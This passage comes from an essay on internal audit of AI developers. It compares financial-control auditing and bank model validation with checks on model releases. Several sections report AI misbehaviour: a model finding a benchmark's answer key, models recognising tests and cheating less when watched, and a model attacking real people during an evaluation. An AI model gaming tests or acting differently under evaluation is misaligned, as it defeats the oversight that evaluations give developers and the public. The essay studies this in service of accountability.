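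Delay is a more serious drawback. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks internal auditors would probably have found flaws in some of OpenAI's methods. The board might then have investigated and had the assessment repeated, which could have added weeks or months. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are about 110 days apart, so a one-month delay would take up more than a quarter of that time.

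Schuett replies that such a delay would be good for society and possibly for the developer. He points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example is weak support, because auditors of risk management do not normally check the facts in a product demo. A better reply is that many audits would not delay a release. Auditors can examine how the company approved last year's models while this year's are in training. If they find a problem serious enough to stop the next release, the audit is working as the board intended.

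A careful developer might still be at a competitive disadvantage to a careless one. Schuett does not want to rely on voluntary adoption. He thinks regulation will eventually be necessary and might require developers to have internal audit. A rule for every developer would remove much of this disadvantage. Without such a rule, the benefit to the public is smaller than he suggests, because some of the delayed company's customers would use a rival's model instead.

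Experts have mostly agreed with Schuett. In a survey of 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, 86% agreed that companies building artificial general intelligence should have an internal audit team. Respondents were not asked what they would give up to have one, which made it easy to agree.

### Other objections

One objection to internal audit is that developers' safety teams already do some of this work. Schuett mentions Anthropic's stress-testing team as a model for what technically skilled auditors might do. But the board still needs someone outside the safety team to check the team's advice and whether management listened to it. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the leadership to make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, and an auditor could count how often that happened and ask why. A stronger objection is that very few people can judge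 a dangerous-capability evaluation, so a developer that moves its best evaluator into internal audit may improve its audit reports but weaken the tests they cover.

Internal audit could also become a formality. Schuett notes a concern from research on external audit that companies may care more about being seen to have an audit than about its contents. He may encourage this himself by telling developers that the first to set up internal audit would get most of the good publicity, since they would get it whether or not the auditors found anything. Vague frameworks make a formality more likely. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause. If a policy says that the company may consider pausing, an auditor who checks only for compliance will never find a violation of that provision.

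The remedy is to have auditors judge whether the rules are adequate as well as whether people follow them. Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lends some support to this approach. The chapter also commits signatories to give whoever is responsible for assurance appropriate resources, including access to information and computing power. Auditors are in a weaker position if they have to ask the research team for computing time before they can repeat its tests.

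Internal audit could also give false comfort. Schuett raised this danger in 2023 but doubted that people at AI companies would rely too much on the auditors. He is probably right about researchers, who would see the auditors' limitations. Directors seem more vulnerable, because they work part-time and would like to hear that things are under control. Auditors can reduce the danger by stating plainly what they did and did not check. "The required tests took place before every release" is a useful conclusion, provided that the auditors state in the next sentence whether anyone checked that the tests could detect the risks they were meant to find.

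The hardest objection to answer is that founders can ignore the auditors. A founder who controls the company can read a critical report and change nothing, without ever interfering in the auditors' work. Management can also remove the problem by changing the rule that auditors check against. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and it published its reasons at length. It was entitled to do this, but auditors who had been using the old commitment as their criterion would have had to find another.

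A report that the board ignores still has some effect, because the directors who received it cannot later say that nobody told them. It might also interest a regulator, since California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, and a written finding would be obvious evidence. Unfortunately, this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer that the auditors write less down. Internal audit is most useful when a board is willing to act but does not know where the problems are, and it does little when the board already knows and will not act.

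### Why outside audit does not replace it

Schuett wants developers to have both internal and external auditors. External auditors are more independent, since they have other clients and no career at the company, and they can report to people other than the board. But an external audit usually covers only one point in time. Schuett argues that internal auditors work all year, see information that the company would not show an outsider, and get to know its habits and culture.

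External financial auditors can miss weaknesses in a company's internal controls. In *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka studied companies that later had to correct their accounts, using confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of company auditors. One significant reason the auditors had not reported the weaknesses was that they had failed to identify the relevant controls to evaluate. An external auditor at an AI developer could make the same mistake, for example by thoroughly testing the approval process for new models without learning that staff release most changes as "updates". An internal auditor is more likely to have heard about this practice.

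Outside assessors also depend on the developer's cooperation. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contained a commitment to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

Financial auditing has long had rules for dividing work between internal and external auditors. The international standard is ISA 610, *Using the Work of Internal Auditors*. External auditors may use the internal audit function's work only if they find that the function's position in the company supports its objectivity, that its staff are competent, and that it works systematically and controls its own quality. Even then, they must repeat some of the function's work, and must do more themselves where the subject requires more judgement or carries a higher risk of error. The external auditors remain solely responsible for their opinion.

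AS 2605, the PCAOB's equivalent for US listed companies, also requires external auditors to assess the internal auditors' competence and objectivity and test some of their work. External auditors cannot rely on internal auditors' work alone for important items in the accounts that are high-risk or very subjective. Both standards let internal auditors carry out procedures under the external auditor's direct supervision, although the UK prohibits this.

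Similar rules would suit AI fairly well for routine evidence. A developer's internal auditors might check the approval dates of every release in the past year. An outside assessor who is satisfied that the auditors are competent and answer to the board could then recheck two or three releases and accept the rest. The assessor could do the same with records of who had access to the model weights. This would leave more time for questions that only a specialist can answer.

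Determining whether a model is hiding its abilities takes a great deal of judgement, and an error could have serious consequences, so by the logic of ISA 610 the outside assessor should do most of the work directly. But a developer is also most likely to refuse access for this work, citing security, and to offer its own staff's results instead. As a compromise, the assessor might design the test and supervise internal auditors as they run it. However, ISA 610 does not allow internal auditors to make the significant judgements in such work, and these would include deciding what a strange result means.

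The assessor would also need to be able to repeat a sample of the tests, so the developer must keep the exact version of the model that the internal auditors examined, along with the prompts, the settings and a record of how hard the auditors tried to draw out its abilities. If the company has since replaced the model and kept only a summary of the results, the assessor could not repeat the tests and would have to trust the auditors' account.

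## How auditing model risk differs from auditing financial controls

Most internal auditors train on financial controls, the measures that keep a company's accounts accurate. A technology company that sets up an audit function will probably hire people with this background, and much of what they know also applies to AI models. For example, they can check whether the right person approved a model much as they would for an invoice. Judging whether the approval was based on a good test is much harder, and experience in financial auditing helps little with it.

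### An audit of financial controls

The PCAOB's *AS 2201* sets out how external auditors examine a US listed company's controls over financial reporting. Internal auditors follow much the same steps when they test those controls for management's annual Sarbanes-Oxley assessment. They work from the top down, starting with the financial statements, then identifying the accounts that could be seriously misstated, and only then looking for the controls that protect those accounts.

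Suppose the fictional developer from the earlier example recorded $3 billion of spending on computing last year. That figure implies several claims, which auditors call assertions:

- the company really received the computing (existence or occurrence);
- no bill is missing (completeness);
- the amounts are right (valuation or allocation);
- the debts are the company's own (rights and obligations);
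- the accounts describe the spending properly (presentation and disclosure).

For each assertion, the auditors ask what could go wrong and whether the resulting error could be material, meaning important enough to influence a reasonable investor. To set the threshold, they often start from a rule of thumb, such as 5% of pre-tax profit, and adjust it. If this developer made $2 billion before tax, that rule would make an error of about $100 million material. The auditors can ignore controls whose failure would have no reasonable possibility of causing a material error, and they do not need to test both when two controls do the same job.

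One key control requires a finance manager to approve every invoice above $1 million after comparing it with the contract and with the computing the company used. The auditors follow one invoice from its arrival to its entry in the accounts, using the same documents and software as the staff and questioning people along the way. This walkthrough is usually enough to judge the control's design. For example, if the manager never sees the usage records, the control would miss a bill for computing the company never received, however careful the manager is.

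To find out whether the control operated, the auditors need evidence from the whole year. AS 2201 ranks the ways of getting it, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the control. Asking staff is never enough on its own, so the auditors take a sample of invoices, inspect the approvals and redo the manager's comparison.

### What a clean sample of 25 shows

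The developer received 400 invoices above $1 million. The auditors chose 25 at random and found that the manager had checked all of them properly, but the manager may still have failed to check some of the other 375 properly.

Let *p* be the exception rate, the share of all the invoices that the manager did not check properly. The chance that 25 random invoices are all clean is about (1 − *p*)<sup>25</sup>. The auditors look for the value of *p* that would make a clean sample only 10% likely:

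(1 − *p*)<sup>25</sup> = 0.10, so *p* = 1 − 0.10<sup>1/25</sup> ≈ 0.088

At 90% confidence, the sample shows only that the exception rate is below about 8.8%, or 35 invoices out of 400. If the manager had skipped one check in twenty, the sample would still have contained no exceptions 28% of the time. A single exception among the 25 would have raised the bound to about 14.7%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the general bound for a sample of *n* items with no failures, at confidence level *c*, as 1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

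Auditors can accept 8.8% because an unchecked invoice is usually correct, and few errors would reach $100 million. Other controls may also catch the error, but how much a second control helps depends on whether the two tend to fail together. If two controls each miss 8.8% of bad invoices and their failures are unrelated, fewer than 0.8% will get past both. But if the same overworked manager runs both, they may miss the same invoices. *R-BED* therefore does not assume independence without evidence, and in this case the safe bound for the pair is still 8.8%.

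### How auditors grade a failure

A control can be effective even if staff occasionally fail to follow it. Auditors grade a weakness by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an error, and by how large that error could be. The lowest grade is a deficiency in a control's design or operation. O'Reilly's *AU-C 265 Communicating Internal Control Related Matters Identified in an Audit* counts a missing control as a deficiency in design. A "significant deficiency" is serious enough to deserve the attention of the people who oversee financial reporting. The top grade, "material weakness", means there is a reasonable possibility that a material error will get past the controls. One material weakness at year-end is enough for auditors to conclude that the company's controls over financial reporting are not effective.

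The grade does not depend on whether an error has happened. Even if the manager approved all 400 invoices unread and every one was correct, the auditors could report a material weakness, because billions of dollars passed through a control that did nothing. They might give a lower grade if another team compared total bills with total usage each month, precisely enough to catch a $100 million error.

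### The same audit of a model release

A control over model risk might require that no model be released until its dangerous-capability evaluations are complete and signed off. The auditors can begin as they did with the invoices, by testing the assertions of occurrence and completeness. Here, occurrence means that the evaluations took place, and completeness means that the control covered every release, including those that staff call updates.

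The auditors trace one model from the end of training to its first outside user. They check whether the version the evaluators tested matches the version on the public servers. They also check when the head of safety signed, and ask what results that person read and what result would have led to a refusal. If nobody can describe a result that would have stopped the release, the control has a design problem, even if every signature is in place.

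The auditors examine all eight of the year's releases, so their findings about that year have no sampling error. Their conclusions about future releases should be more cautious, because eight clean releases, treated as a sample of how the company behaves, rule out only a failure rate above 25%, at 90% confidence. Software that blocks unsigned releases is a better reason than this short record to expect the ninth release to go well.

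| Question | Evidence | Do financial audit methods answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did every release go through the control? | The release log, compared with the models that customers can reach | Yes |
| Did the evaluators test the version that the company released? | Version identifiers from the test and release systems | Yes |
| Did the right person sign before the release? | Approval records taken directly from the software | Yes |
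| Did that person see the results and understand them? | Interviews, meeting notes and questions sent to the evaluators | Partly |
| Did the evaluators try hard enough to draw out the capability? | Prompts, tools, time spent and comparison with other testers' results | Only with expert help |
| Did the evaluation measure the capability? | Research on whether test scores predict what people can do with the model | No |

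In a financial audit, repeating a control provides the strongest evidence because the auditor can work out the right answer, for example by checking an invoice against the contract and usage records. An auditor who repeats a dangerous-capability evaluation and gets the same score has shown that the evaluators reported their work accurately, but a badly designed test can produce the same misleading score every time.

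*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a score stopped measuring what it was supposed to. BrowseComp tests how well a model can research difficult questions on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out from the style of the questions that it was probably taking BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it. An auditor checking the records would have found a completed test and a genuine score, but the score would have been little evidence of how well the model does ordinary web research.

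The auditors at the fictional developer can therefore give reasonable assurance that the company completed and signed off its planned evaluations before each release. They may have to tell the board that they cannot determine whether those evaluations could have detected a dangerous capability.

### Unsettled criteria and no agreed materiality

Under AS 2201, auditors and managers must judge financial controls against the same recognised framework. Dangerous-capability evaluations have no equivalent framework, and Gomez and colleagues describe their standards and methods as nascent. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same biological-weapons evaluation was adequate without either having made a mistake.

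Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for drawing a conclusion about safety from a test. The test must be large enough to separate a real difference from chance, its inputs must resemble those the model will receive in use, and the result must hold beyond the particular prompts tested. An auditor could turn these conditions into questions for the evaluation team. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, go further and want outside auditors to be able to define the measures and criteria themselves, rather than only confirm the company's choices. This is harder for internal auditors, because the following year they would be auditing against a standard they had written.

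Materiality is harder to judge for model risk than for financial controls. The damage from an accounting error is naturally measured in money and often has a limit. AS 2201 notes that a company can generally overstate an account by no more than the amount recorded in it. The harm from a misused model falls mainly on people outside the company, and no figure in the accounts limits it.

The financial test also leaves out remote possibilities, which is sensible for invoices. But the main reason for the release control is the remote chance that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon, so an auditor who ignored remote possibilities would ignore most of the risk.

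A board could settle the matter for its own company by defining serious failures in advance. For example, it could treat any release without a complete biological-weapons evaluation as the equivalent of a material weakness, whatever the model's capabilities turned out to be. This would follow the financial rule that a weakness can be serious before any harm has occurred. But another board might choose a more lenient definition, so clean reports from two developers would not mean the same thing.

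### Three million tests

An invoice has a supplier, an amount and a date, whereas a chatbot user can type anything, in any language and over any number of messages, and can often attach files or connect other software. Evaluators can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and they do not know how well that fraction represents the rest.

Even if they could draw test requests at random from real use, rare failures would take an enormous number of tests to rule out. Suppose a developer wants to show, at 95% confidence, that a model gives seriously harmful help in no more than one request in a million. The calculation is the same as for the invoices, except that the unknown is now the number of tests, *n*:

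(1 − 0.000001)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999999 ≈ 2,995,731

To show that a model meets a target of one failure in a million requests, the developer needs about three million independent trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 4.7 million in total with no second failure. An expert who spent ten minutes judging each answer would need about 250 working years to judge three million. Automated grading is much faster, but someone must show that the grader doesn't miss the rare failures. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could meet the target and still fail 100 times a day.

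Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take an expected 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years. Aviation therefore relies heavily on evidence about how engineers specified, wrote and reviewed the software. AI developers can provide less of this evidence, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from code that engineers write line by line.

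The trials must also be independent. Three million rewordings of the same 500 questions give much less information than three million separate requests. If the model refuses all 500 for the same reason, most of the rewordings repeat a result the evaluators already have.

The calculation does not hold for adversaries, because it assumes that harmful requests turn up at a steady rate, as if users picked them at random. An attacker searches for wording that works. Suppose one phrasing gets past the safeguards every time, but nobody would ever use it by accident. A test of three million ordinary requests would probably find no failures. If somebody then discovers the phrasing and posts it online, the failure rate for everyone who copies it will be close to 100%. The test result would be correct for ordinary users, but it would not measure the risk from the attackers the safeguards were meant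 to stop.

Financial auditors also deal with adversaries. AS 2201 tells them to consider fraud and notes that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than honest error. But a fraudster normally needs a position in or near the company, and each attempt risks discovery. Anyone with an account can attack a public chatbot, often hundreds of times, and share the attacks that work.

Testing is still useful, and Kaur's calculations help show what it can establish. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 harmful prompts, the number in a public test called AdvBench, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 towards a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1%. The same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3 towards a rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1%, which is very weak evidence. Kaur examined eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small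 for rare, catastrophic ones.

Skilled attackers can provide more evidence than a long list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If this team attacks a model and fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. If an unsafe model failed on one prompt in a thousand and a safe one half as often, a fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as much. But if the team breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure provides no evidence. So an auditor should ask what else the red team has attacked and how often it succeeded, because a failed attack by a team that has never broken anything is little evidence of safety.

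### Findings that expire

An auditor who tests the invoice control in September and reports on it at the end of December must decide how much more evidence to gather for the last three months. If the risk is low and little has changed, asking the staff may be enough. Financial controls usually change slowly, and an automated one should work the same way until someone changes the software.

Conclusions about models go out of date much faster than conclusions about financial controls. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about the model itself to go out of date faster than findings about anything else an auditor might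 examine at a developer, partly because people keep inventing new ways to get past safeguards.

Even if the model itself does not change, a developer might connect it to a web browser, loosen a filter that annoyed customers, or give it more time to work on each request, and the old evaluation would no longer describe what the public is using. Auditors could list the model version, filters, tools and usage limits that their conclusion depends on, and ask the release team to alert them whenever one of these changes. The release team cannot alert them when a stranger discovers a new attack, so auditors also need to know who at the company watches for attacks and how quickly that person can get a model retested.

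### Models that recognise tests

People often behave better when an auditor is watching. AS 2201 partly allows for this by ranking observation of staff as weaker evidence than inspection of documents, and by telling auditors to vary their tests from year to year to keep them unpredictable. A model may also behave differently during a test, unlike a document, which does not change when an auditor reads it.

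The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The results in those cases are not necessarily wrong, because a model can consider the possibility and reject it, or accept it and behave exactly as it otherwise would.

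Other models can also tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real conversations. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. These models were asked to make the distinction, and they may consider it less often when nobody asks. *SayDo* (2026), which tested models on hazardous robot tasks, found signs that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of those in which it controlled the robot step by step. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

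Auditors need to know whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, and the evidence on this is less complete. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a researcher who writes as peralice, describes an experiment in which models could complete a task by cheating. Some prompts included a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that sentence, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

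In *SayDo*, DeepSeek's model behaved unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. In one unsafe episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but it poured the liquid because it decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated behaviour audits. In 43% of the records, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing on whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An auditor would need to know both to decide how far to discount the results.

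Test results can be biased in either direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because it treats the situation as a test, or badly because it treats its actions in a simulation as having no consequences. In a test of dangerous capabilities, it might also deliberately perform below its ability.

More testing of the same kind does not solve the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with a case in which half of the data comes from tests and half from real use. One model behaves safely in every test and never in real use, while another behaves safely half the time in both. Their average scores are the same, so extra runs cannot distinguish them unless someone compares the two settings. In another example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below the limit of 10%. If recognising the test lowered that rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%, and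 the model should have failed.

Repeating a control is normally the strongest audit evidence, but repeating a model evaluation is less reliable because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, as staff may when an auditor watches them. Records of what the model did for real users may be better evidence, although they are harder to interpret and raise privacy problems. An auditor could ask the evaluation team to run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and to compare both sets of results with those records. A large difference would be an audit finding, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring because the team might have missed a sign that the model detected.

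When a model may have believed a test wasn't real, its bad results are still better evidence than its good ones. A model that gives dangerous instructions in a test is able to give them, whatever it believed about its situation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give a good reason not to dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought nothing was real. They investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during one of AISI's tests, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned that the people were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's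 reasoning mentions a simulation. An internal auditor could check whether the developer has thrown out any results for that reason, and who decided to.

### How banks validate models

Banks have had to judge models for much longer than AI developers have, and their practice falls between auditing invoices and auditing frontier AI. A bank might use a model to estimate how many borrowers will default. From 2011 to 2026, the main US guidance on such models was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve supervisory letter. Its best-known idea is "effective challenge", which means that people who did not build a model examine it critically and can get it changed. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea. The challengers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on what they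 find.

Checking the model itself is called validation. Validators examine the model's assumptions and data, and where its theory is hard to assess, they may compare it with other models instead. They also compare its predictions with what happened. If a bank's model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 6% did, the bank has a good reason to adjust or replace it. Validators keep monitoring the model as customers and markets change.

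The greatest advantage banks have over AI developers is that they can compare predictions with outcomes. Thousands of borrowers repay or default each year, so a bank eventually finds out if its credit model is bad. A developer that predicts its model will not help anyone cause a catastrophe hopes never to see a case that proves the prediction wrong. Minor misuse is common enough to count, but it may be a poor guide to severe misuse.

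The division of labour carries over to AI model audits better than the statistical methods do. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, which matches the three lines model, internal auditors generally leave validation to others and assess whether the bank's model risk management is rigorous and effective. At an AI developer, a separate team of evaluators would take the place of the validators.

The Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) also announced the guidance to the banks it supervises. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks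 the law.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. A footnote explains that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI remain covered. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage the risks of generative and agentic AI under the general expectations that apply to all their activities. The regulators said they would request information about these kinds of AI, and in July 2026 *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described that request as planned. A US bank therefore has more detailed guidance for checking a traditional credit model than a chatbot.

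An AI developer's auditors can still borrow the idea of effective challenge, because much of it leaves records. For each of the year's eight releases, the auditors could list the objections that evaluators raised, who answered them and what changed as a result. They could also check whether the evaluators had enough time and access to find problems. If the evaluators raised no objections all year, the models may have been fine, or the evaluators may have missed problems. The auditors could learn more by giving the evaluators a deliberately flawed test report and seeing whether anyone notices.

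## What would be examined, with what access and how often

Before auditors at an AI developer can start work, someone has to decide what they will examine, what they may see and how often they will return. The most detailed account of these choices is a December 2025 paper by Gomez and colleagues, written for the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, an organisation in London. It draws on auditing standards and research on AI governance. Gomez and colleagues did not test any of the arrangements at a developer, so the paper is a good guide to the options and the arguments for each but cannot show which ones work. Their ratings of an option's cost or disruption as high, medium or low are their own judgement.

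### Models, systems and governance

Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. A model-level audit examines what the model does or could do. A system-level audit examines the technology and staff around the model, including the security of its weights, the monitoring of its users and the response to incidents. A governance-level audit examines who makes the decisions, what information they have and who can overrule them.

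A single risk usually involves all three levels. Suppose the risk is that an outsider uses the model for a major cyberattack. To work out what to audit, Gomez and colleagues trace the steps that would lead to the harm and look for where the developer could prevent it.

| What the developer must do | What the auditors examine | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Find out that the model has the capability | Evaluations of its hacking ability | Model |
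| Block dangerous requests | Classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers | Model |
| Notice misuse after release | Monitoring of users | System |
| Contain an attack | Incident response | System |
| Decide whether to release the model at all | The release decision and the evidence behind it | Governance |

Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger. For example, auditors could check whether the developer fixed the weaknesses that red-teaming exposed or only blocked the exact prompts the red team used. These audits are also the most expensive and the most likely to delay a release, and their findings go out of date fastest. They don't show whether the model is protected from theft. A model that refuses every dangerous request is still dangerous if somebody can copy its weights, because a thief can run it without the classifiers and try to train the refusals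 away.

System-level audits resemble ordinary IT audits, so auditors can use established methods and need less knowledge of AI. Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical but typical finding, in which a company deletes users' conversations on its normal schedule, before investigators can use them to work out how an incident happened. The auditors recommend keeping flagged conversations longer, perhaps for 90 days. Findings at this level stay valid longer than findings about the model, because companies change their logging and access controls less often than they change their models. But the audit does not measure the danger that the controls have to contain. For example, it might show that staff respond to every alert within an hour without showing how many attacks never cause an alert.

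Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a problem that a system-level audit could have found. The company uses automated monitors to flag possible flaws in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Auditors could discover this without knowing how to repair an environment. They could ask an expert who had not handled the dismissed flags to review a sample of them again, then count the disagreements.

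Governance-level audits are the cheapest, since auditors mostly read documents and interview people. They might look for a case in which the safety framework stopped or changed a release, or check whether any release went ahead despite an unresolved objection. Gomez and colleagues expect these findings to stay valid longest because decision-making structures rarely change. This may be too optimistic for AI developers, where responsibilities can stay the same on paper while the people who understood them move to other jobs. They note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025. In 2026, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

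### Good paperwork at Equifax

A company whose controls are failing can also get a good report from a governance-level audit. Gomez and colleagues use the example of Equifax, a US credit reporting company from which attackers took the personal data of 148 million people in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it had not fixed a vulnerability it knew about.

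The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) summarises an investigation by the committee's Republican staff, who described an "execution gap" between the company's IT policies and its operations. Equifax had let more than 300 security certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring its most important domains. Monitoring equipment may need these digital credentials to read encrypted traffic. One had been expired for 19 months, so Equifax could not see the data leaving during the breach.

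Auditors who read Equifax's policies could have concluded that the company had a sensible security process. If they had also asked for a list of certificates and their expiry dates, they would have found the problem without any advanced technical skill. Similarly, an AI developer's safety committee might carefully discuss a release and approve it, relying on a statement that the company monitors all use of the model, when nobody had connected the monitoring software to the newest product. Auditors who read only the minutes of that meeting would not discover the gap.

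Even if the monitoring works perfectly, a product manager might have the authority to switch it off for an important customer. Technical tests would miss this if nobody had used that authority yet. A small audit team can't examine every control at every level, but it can choose one release and follow it from the evaluations to the committee's decision and then to the monitoring of users.

### Four kinds of information

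The conclusions auditors can reach depend on what they are allowed to see. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) sort this information into four kinds in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They meant the classification for outside reviewers, but Gomez and colleagues also apply it to internal audit.

| Kind of information | Examples | What it lets auditors judge |
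|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, the safety framework | What the company intends and who is responsible |
| Procedural | Written procedures, evaluation methods, system documentation | Whether a control would work if people followed it |
| Operational | Staff interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether people follow it in practice |
| Technical | Evaluation results, system logs, code, model weights | Whether the software and the model behave as the company believes |

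Suppose a developer has a rule that nobody may copy a model's weights without approval from two people. The auditors learn from the structural information that the head of security is responsible for the rule, and from the procedural information that the request form has spaces for two approvals, so the design looks sound. An engineer then shows them how the process works in practice and mentions that one colleague approves every request without reading it. Finally, the auditors find in the system logs three copies made without a request. If they had stopped at the written procedure, they would have correctly reported that the control was well designed, but missed both problems.

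The kind of information auditors have also affects how firmly they can state their conclusion. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Two-way Mapping* (2024) includes the profession's definition of assurance services, which bases the choice between limited and reasonable assurance on the nature, timing and extent of the auditors' procedures. Gomez and colleagues infer that each type of audit needs a minimum level of access for reasonable assurance. An audit of the model or the systems around it needs technical information, while an audit of governance usually needs much less. Homewood and colleagues call a review that uses only structural information "minimalist", and warn that it would provide little assurance that a company complies with its framework.

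Homewood and colleagues rate the confidentiality of written procedures as low, but Gomez and colleagues consider procedural information moderately sensitive, because a description of how a safeguard works can help someone get around it. Both ratings can be right, since a description of how a classifier recognises a dangerous request needs more protection than a description of who signs a form. Some technical evidence isn't secret. For example, auditors can test a publicly available model's refusals without special permission, because anyone can send it requests.

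### How to protect sensitive material

A developer can give auditors partial access. Gomez and colleagues describe three protections, which the developer can combine.

Tiered access gives each auditor only the material their work requires. General auditors can read policies, governance documents, and personnel and finance records through the company's normal systems. Auditors with technical training can also examine model weights, red-team logs and dangerous-capability evaluations, but only in a clean room.

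A clean room is a computing environment where people can examine material but cannot take it away. It has no connection to outside networks, it disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, and it records everything the auditors do. To examine the most sensitive items, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, auditors would have to go to a secure room at the company's headquarters.

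The developer can also limit how long a session lasts and how many requests an auditor may send to a model. These limits make it harder for a dishonest auditor, or a thief with an auditor's password, to extract a large amount of information. OpenAI has given outside testers access to models' hidden reasoning on such terms.

If the managers under audit can read the records of the auditors' activity, they will know which files the auditors have opened and may guess who has been talking to them. A developer could avoid this by sending the detailed records only to someone outside the department under audit. The security team would still receive an alert if an auditor tried to copy a large file.

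### Unrestricted access and the security of model weights

The IIA's Standards base the authority of internal auditors on their direct reporting line to the board, which gives them "free and unrestricted access" to activities across the company, including its records, staff and property. Auditors need this access because a manager who can choose what they see can hide evidence of a failure. The conflict of interest is especially obvious at an AI developer, where the security team that controls access to the model weights is also one of the teams the auditors most need to check. If that team could refuse any request on security grounds, it could block requests that would expose its own failures.

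The security team also has a strong case against giving auditors permanent access to model weights. Anyone who steals the weights has the model permanently, and every additional account with access is another account to attack. In 2026 Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to the systems that store its model weights. Giving an audit team permanent access would reverse part of that work. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. This evidence applies less to internal auditors, who are usually employees and work within the company's own defences, but employees can also steal things or lose their passwords.

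The IIA's Standards reduce this conflict by also requiring auditors to protect the information they obtain. They recommend that the CAE periodically check whether auditors still need their access, and that companies revoke permissions that are no longer necessary. Auditors therefore have a right to obtain the evidence an audit requires, but not necessarily to keep a copy of everything.

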